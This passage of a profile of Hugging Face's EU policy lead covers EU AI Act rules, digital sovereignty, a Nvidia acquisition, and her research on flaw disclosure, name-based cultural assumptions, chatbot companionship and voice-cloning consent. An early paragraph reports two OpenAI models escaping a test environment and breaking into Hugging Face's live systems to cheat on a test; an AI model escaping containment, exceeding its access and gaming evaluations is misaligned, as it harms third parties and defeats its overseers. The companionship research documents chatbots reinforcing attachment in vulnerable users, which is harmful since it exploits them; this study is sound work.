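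Hugging Face's point about small teams applied more in principle than in practice at that stage. In August 2025, Osborne and colleagues knew of no model that was both open-source under the Act and in the systemic-risk category, so the burden on open developers was also still hypothetical. Hugging Face had a commercial interest too, because its business depends on people sharing models freely.

The final Code, published in July 2025, kept all four risks on its main list, but it offers small and medium-sized companies simpler ways to comply, which addresses part of the complaint. Hugging Face got little on public disclosure. The transparency chapter requires developers to publish contact details so that the AI Office and companies building on a model can request its documentation, but they don't have to publish the documentation itself. The requirement to publish a summary of training data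 comes from the Act.

A year later, Hugging Face experienced the kind of event it had thought implausible. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on the test. Stan describes it as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems.

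The incident makes the "science-fiction" remark look wrong, at least for the milder forms of loss of control. The models went beyond their developer's limits without a malicious user telling them to. The incident was still far from the worst scenario, in which people can no longer shut a system down. Because the models got in by hacking, the one risk Hugging Face had agreed was concrete and testable, the case for treating cyberattacks and loss of control as separate risks also looks weaker.

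The AI Office gained its enforcement powers days later, on 2 August. It can now demand documents, run evaluations, request access to the most advanced models, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan. Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of security incidents during cybersecurity tests.

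### Open source and digital sovereignty

In June 2025, an article appeared on Kaffee's Hub account about digital sovereignty, meaning a state's ability to run and control its own digital infrastructure, data and technology. *Open Source AI* (2025) argues that governments should invest in open-source AI to strengthen their digital sovereignty. A country that rents access to a closed model cannot inspect the model's training data or correct its biases, and the supplier can raise the price or cut off access.

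A government can adapt an open model to local languages and laws and run it on its own computers, so sensitive data stays in the country. Local researchers gain experience by working on the model itself, and regulators can more easily check whether it complies with the law. One of the article's examples is Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages that builds on the work of the French company Mistral.

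The argument is strongest for models whose makers publish everything, including the training data. The article says models with only public weights help "to a more limited extent", yet it praises Meta's Llama, which is one of these. Two months later, Osborne, Kaffee and colleagues used a version of Llama as their example of a model without a free and open-source licence. A government could run Llama on its own machines but would depend on Meta's licence terms and could not examine its training data.

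Running a model locally also takes chips, electricity and skilled staff. The article's solution is small models that work on modest equipment. This is reasonable for many public services, but a country still depends on others when it needs the most capable systems or has to buy the hardware.

Hugging Face later joined Mozilla, Mistral and many other organisations in signing the Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* of November 2025, which urged EU leaders to follow a five-point plan for using open-source AI to strengthen digital sovereignty.

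### Kaffee's post and Hugging Face's ownership in 2026

In August 2026, Kaffee's WeAreDevelopers speaker profile still listed her as EU Policy Lead and Applied Researcher. Hugging Face's published EU work had slowed by then. In May 2026, the company's list of policy submissions included three to the US government from that year, but the latest EU entry was a May 2025 response on the rules for general-purpose models. The list had no entry on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, including the AI Act.

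In July 2026, the European Commission said it was examining a research report that accused Hugging Face of making it easy to find tools for generating sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Commission pointed to both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

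On 3 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the Hub would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department is looking into whether the purchase would give Nvidia control over an important channel for distributing AI, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarises in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

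The sale had not closed by early December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies still expect to complete it in the first half of 2027. If they do, Kaffee will be doing policy work for a different kind of company. In its comments on the Code, Hugging Face argued for small developers against rules that suited the largest ones. Nvidia was one of the seven developers that Kaffee's 2024 guide named as having trained a model above the systemic-risk threshold.

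## Research at Hugging Face on companionship, identity and consent

The other half of Kaffee's job is applied research, done with colleagues at Hugging Face, the Wikimedia Foundation and the Copenhagen group.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Someone who finds a security flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a similar system for AI that would also cover problems such as bias. Sven Cattell belongs to AI Village, a community of security researchers. A mid-2024 version of the paper lists Kaffee's affiliation as Hugging Face, so Kaffee had joined by about then.

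AI models make mistakes even when they work as intended, so a spam filter that misses one email isn't broken. Cattell and colleagues therefore define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits that developers would state in the model card, the document that describes a model.

For example, a model card might promise that an image generator shows each profession with the same demographic mix as in the United States. If a user finds a different mix, they can send the developer the prompts and images. The developer may accept the report or reject it, for instance because the sample was biased. The user can appeal a rejection to an independent panel, which may look at the developer's confidential data. Once the developer accepts a flaw, an automatic test checks later versions of the model for it.

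The weak point is that developers write their own model cards, so a developer who promises little can be held responsible for few flaws. Cattell and colleagues would also cover widespread uses of a model that its developer never listed, but they don't say how widespread a use must be. Their approach also relies on developers wanting to know about flaws. They planned a trial at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for a flaw-reporting system, cites their work.

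### What Wikipedia's editors need from AI

Kaffee also returned to research on Wikipedia. *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) reviews the datasets that researchers build from Wikipedia and its sister projects. Isaac Johnson and Miriam Redi work at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts those projects.

They found that AI developers use Wikipedia heavily but mostly test their models on tasks that serve readers, such as answering questions. Editors need help with other work, such as finding sources, spotting vandalism and following long discussions. FreshWiki, one of the datasets they recommend, comes closer to editors' needs because it can be used to test whether the citations in a machine-written article support its text, but it exists only in English.

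Johnson and colleagues ask for more tests based on Wikipedia's own rules, and for models that are open, work in many languages and are small enough for the Wikimedia Foundation to run. They also want developers to use material beyond Wikipedia's articles, such as its discussion pages and the historical documents that volunteers transcribe for Wikisource. In a 2024 article on the Hub, Kaffee had already called for more Wikimedia datasets there.

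### What a model assumes from a name

In a 2025 post, Kaffee wrote that new acquaintances often start speaking French, although Kaffee's French is "très basic". The post was about *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether language models make the same kind of assumption, using the 30 most popular first names from each of 30 countries, 900 in all. Siddhesh Pawar, Arnav Arora and Isabelle Augenstein were in Copenhagen, where Kaffee had earlier worked on the values that models express in different languages.

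They gave each model the user's name ("My name is Jun", for example) and asked it general questions about food and drink, clothing, or traditions. They asked everything in English, because the language of a question would itself suggest where the user came from. They used a separate language model to classify whether each answer favoured one country's culture, based mainly on the first suggestion. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 91% of 300 answers.

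Models favour some countries, including the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy, even when they have no name to go on. Pawar and colleagues subtracted this tendency:

*effect of the name = share of answers favouring the culture with the name − share favouring it without the name*

For questions about clothing, the share rose from 0.1% to 5%, and for traditions it rose from 6.1% to 9.8%. The association was strongest for Japan, Korea, India and the United States, at 20% to 35%. For Canada, Sweden and Switzerland, some models gave fewer suggestions from the country when given a name from that country.

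Pawar and colleagues call this strong evidence of cultural presumptions. It is strong for a few countries, but only 7% of answers favoured the name's culture when the name was found in one country, and 4% when several countries shared it. For shared names, one country tended to dominate. "Jun" led to Japanese suggestions in about 20% of cases, Chinese in 10% and Philippine in 3%, while "James" was linked to the United States in 12% and to Canada in under 1%.

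Pawar and colleagues also asked the models where names came from, first letting them list several countries and then making them choose one. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, a model listed Canada but then chose another country, which they call "flattening". However, a model that must pick one country for "James" will be right more often if it picks the United States, so the test partly measures sensible guessing.

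Suggesting sushi to someone called Takashi may be welcome, but it may annoy a Takashi who grew up in Brazil. Pawar and colleagues say that no purely technical test can determine when such personalisation becomes stereotyping, because it depends on the social context and on what the user wants. They want models to disclose their assumptions to users. In the post, Kaffee asked whether AI should adapt to a name at all. The researchers didn't ask users, so the study doesn't show how many would mind.

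A name is also only one way to convey a user's background to a model. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways across seven models and found that the choice could change the conclusions about bias. The figures for names may therefore not hold when a user states a nationality outright.

### Chatbots as companions

Some users treat a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) presents a test of how general-purpose chatbots respond to these users. Kaffee and Giada Pistilli, also at Hugging Face, contributed equally to the paper.

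They began with 698 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT that contained the word "companion", and chose 53 with detailed personal accounts. From these they drew up a list of 32 behaviours in four groups:

- **Assistant traits**, such as giving the chatbot a name or finding it funny
- **Relationship and intimacy**, such as calling it a romantic partner or preferring it to people
- **Emotional investment**, such as losing track of time while talking to it
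- **User vulnerabilities**, such as turning to it in grief or instead of a therapist

Three language models then each wrote four messages per behaviour for 31 of the behaviours. The researchers removed four poor messages, which left 368. Only the behaviours come from real users. For "love", for example, the models had to write messages in which the user expresses love "in an emotionally genuine way".

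In one of the "love" messages, the user thanked the chatbot and called it "the only one who truly understands me". Google's Gemma-3 replied that this "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)", but noted that it was an AI. OpenAI's o3-mini offered to listen at any time and added that the user deserved support from other people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was also warm, but gave more space to encouraging human relationships. Microsoft's Phi-4 mentioned professional counsellors.

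Another language model, Qwen-3, rated each reply low, medium or high on ten traits. Four traits reinforce companionship: agreeing too readily, sounding human, presenting the chatbot as better than people, and keeping the user talking. Four set boundaries: pointing the user to other people, saying that a chatbot can't replace a professional, explaining that it is a program, and declining to claim human qualities. The other two are neutral. A reply can both reinforce companionship and set boundaries, as o3-mini's did.

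All four models reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 most clearly and Phi-4 least. They rarely presented themselves as better than people. The *AI-Companionship Leaderboard*, an online ranking based on the test, lists scores for these models and two newer ones from OpenAI. A higher score means the model reinforced companionship more often.

| Model | Assistant traits | Relationship and intimacy | Emotional investment | User vulnerabilities | Average |
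|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 97.9 | 91.4 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 |
| o4-mini | 90.9 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 76.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.5 | 84.9 | 61.7 | 85.7 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 78.3 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 75.9 |
| o3-mini | 88.1 | 84.9 | 71.7 | 53.6 | 74.6 |
| Phi-4 | 79.7 | 74.2 | 48.3 | 35.7 | 59.5 |

Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer boundaries when users are more vulnerable. That fits Claude, which was the most likely to refuse to claim human qualities when users spoke of love but set few boundaries when they described personal struggles. It doesn't fit o3-mini or Phi-4, which with vulnerable users had their lowest scores for reinforcement and set more boundaries than Claude did.

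They also say these habits come from instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. That may be right, but they tested only instruction-tuned models, so they couldn't compare them with models that lacked this training.

The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. For this version, Kaffee and colleagues replaced o3-mini with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and reinforcement was still more common in every model. In their conference slides, they report that GPT-5-mini set stronger boundaries than o4-mini but users found it "colder". On the leaderboard, the two models have almost the same average, and GPT-5-mini reinforced companionship more often with vulnerable users. Both results can be true because a model can set more boundaries and still be encouraging.

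### Longer conversations and newer models

A test with single messages is easy to repeat and puts every model in the same situation, so it is useful for comparing them. In this test, all the models set boundaries by explaining their technical limits when users said that a chatbot was growing or learning. But the test can't show what happens after weeks of conversation. It also can't show whether a reply does harm, because someone who is grieving, for example, may need a warm answer.

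The test also had no ordinary messages for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the encouragement was a response to affection, since chatbots often end with a follow-up question whatever the subject. The 2025 paper reports no check of Qwen-3's ratings against human ratings.

Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) addressed some of these problems in *CoMPASS*. They had a language model play four users, including a student and a recently widowed retiree, in conversations of up to 12 exchanges. The user gradually treated the chatbot as more human, became more attached to it, relied on it more, or did all three. In a control group, the user did none of these. The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models that were free to use in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

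All eight models sounded more human and returned more affection as the user pushed for it, according to their main judge's ratings. When the user did all three things at once, six of the eight reinforced the attachment significantly more than in the control group. Models from the same company behaved similarly, which suggests a company's training choices matter more than a model's size.

But the result depended partly on which model did the judging. Singh and colleagues used two judges, which ranked the models in the same order but led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. This is a reason to trust INTIMA's ranking more than its exact scores, which come from a single judge.

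*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used INTIMA's labels and two other sets of labels to rate chatbot replies in longer conversations. It compared replies to equally personal messages that followed different histories. Models responded differently depending on how much the user had already confided, which a test using a single message with no history can't detect. The difference showed particularly in whether models accepted or challenged the user's view, and it often lasted for several exchanges after the user had gone back to small talk.

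### Consent for voice cloning

In October 2025, Kaffee and Margaret Mitchell published a prototype called the voice consent gate in Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent*. Voice-cloning programs can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. This can help people who have lost the ability to speak, but it also allows fraud and fake statements, such as the robocalls that used a copy of Joe Biden's voice.

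The gate makes the program wait until the speaker has agreed aloud:

1. A language model writes two new sentences. The first gives consent and names the cloning program. The second is about an everyday subject, such as the weather, and adds a wider range of sounds.
2. The speaker reads both into a microphone. Mitchell and Kaffee recommend not allowing uploads, so that nobody can use an old recording.
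3. Speech recognition checks the words against the text.
4. If they match, the cloning program starts and uses that same recording to learn the voice.

The last step is clever because the program has no sample of the voice until someone records the consent. The sentences are new each time, so an impostor can't simply search for a clip of the speaker saying them.

However, the gate checks only the words and doesn't verify who is speaking. Mitchell and Kaffee acknowledge that an impostor could produce the sentences with another cloning program. They suggest comparing the voice with other recordings of the speaker or looking for signs that the sound came from a live microphone. Comparing recordings would do little against a good copy, because it is designed to sound like the speaker.

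But an impostor who can do this already has a copy of the voice and gains little by getting past the gate. The larger problem is that other cloning programs have no gate, and anyone who runs the open code can remove this one. Mitchell and Kaffee also describe a variant in which the speaker gives consent and then uploads other recordings. Unless the program compares the voices, one person could consent to the cloning of someone else's voice.

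Consent in the demonstration is also very broad. Once the gate opens, the user can type any text and hear it in the speaker's voice, so the speaker has agreed to the copy but not to what the copy is used to say. The gate is most useful for a company that wants to prevent careless or casual misuse of its own service. One reader pointed out that it also stops a scammer from getting a usable recording with an innocent-sounding request, because the victim has to say out loud what the recording is for.
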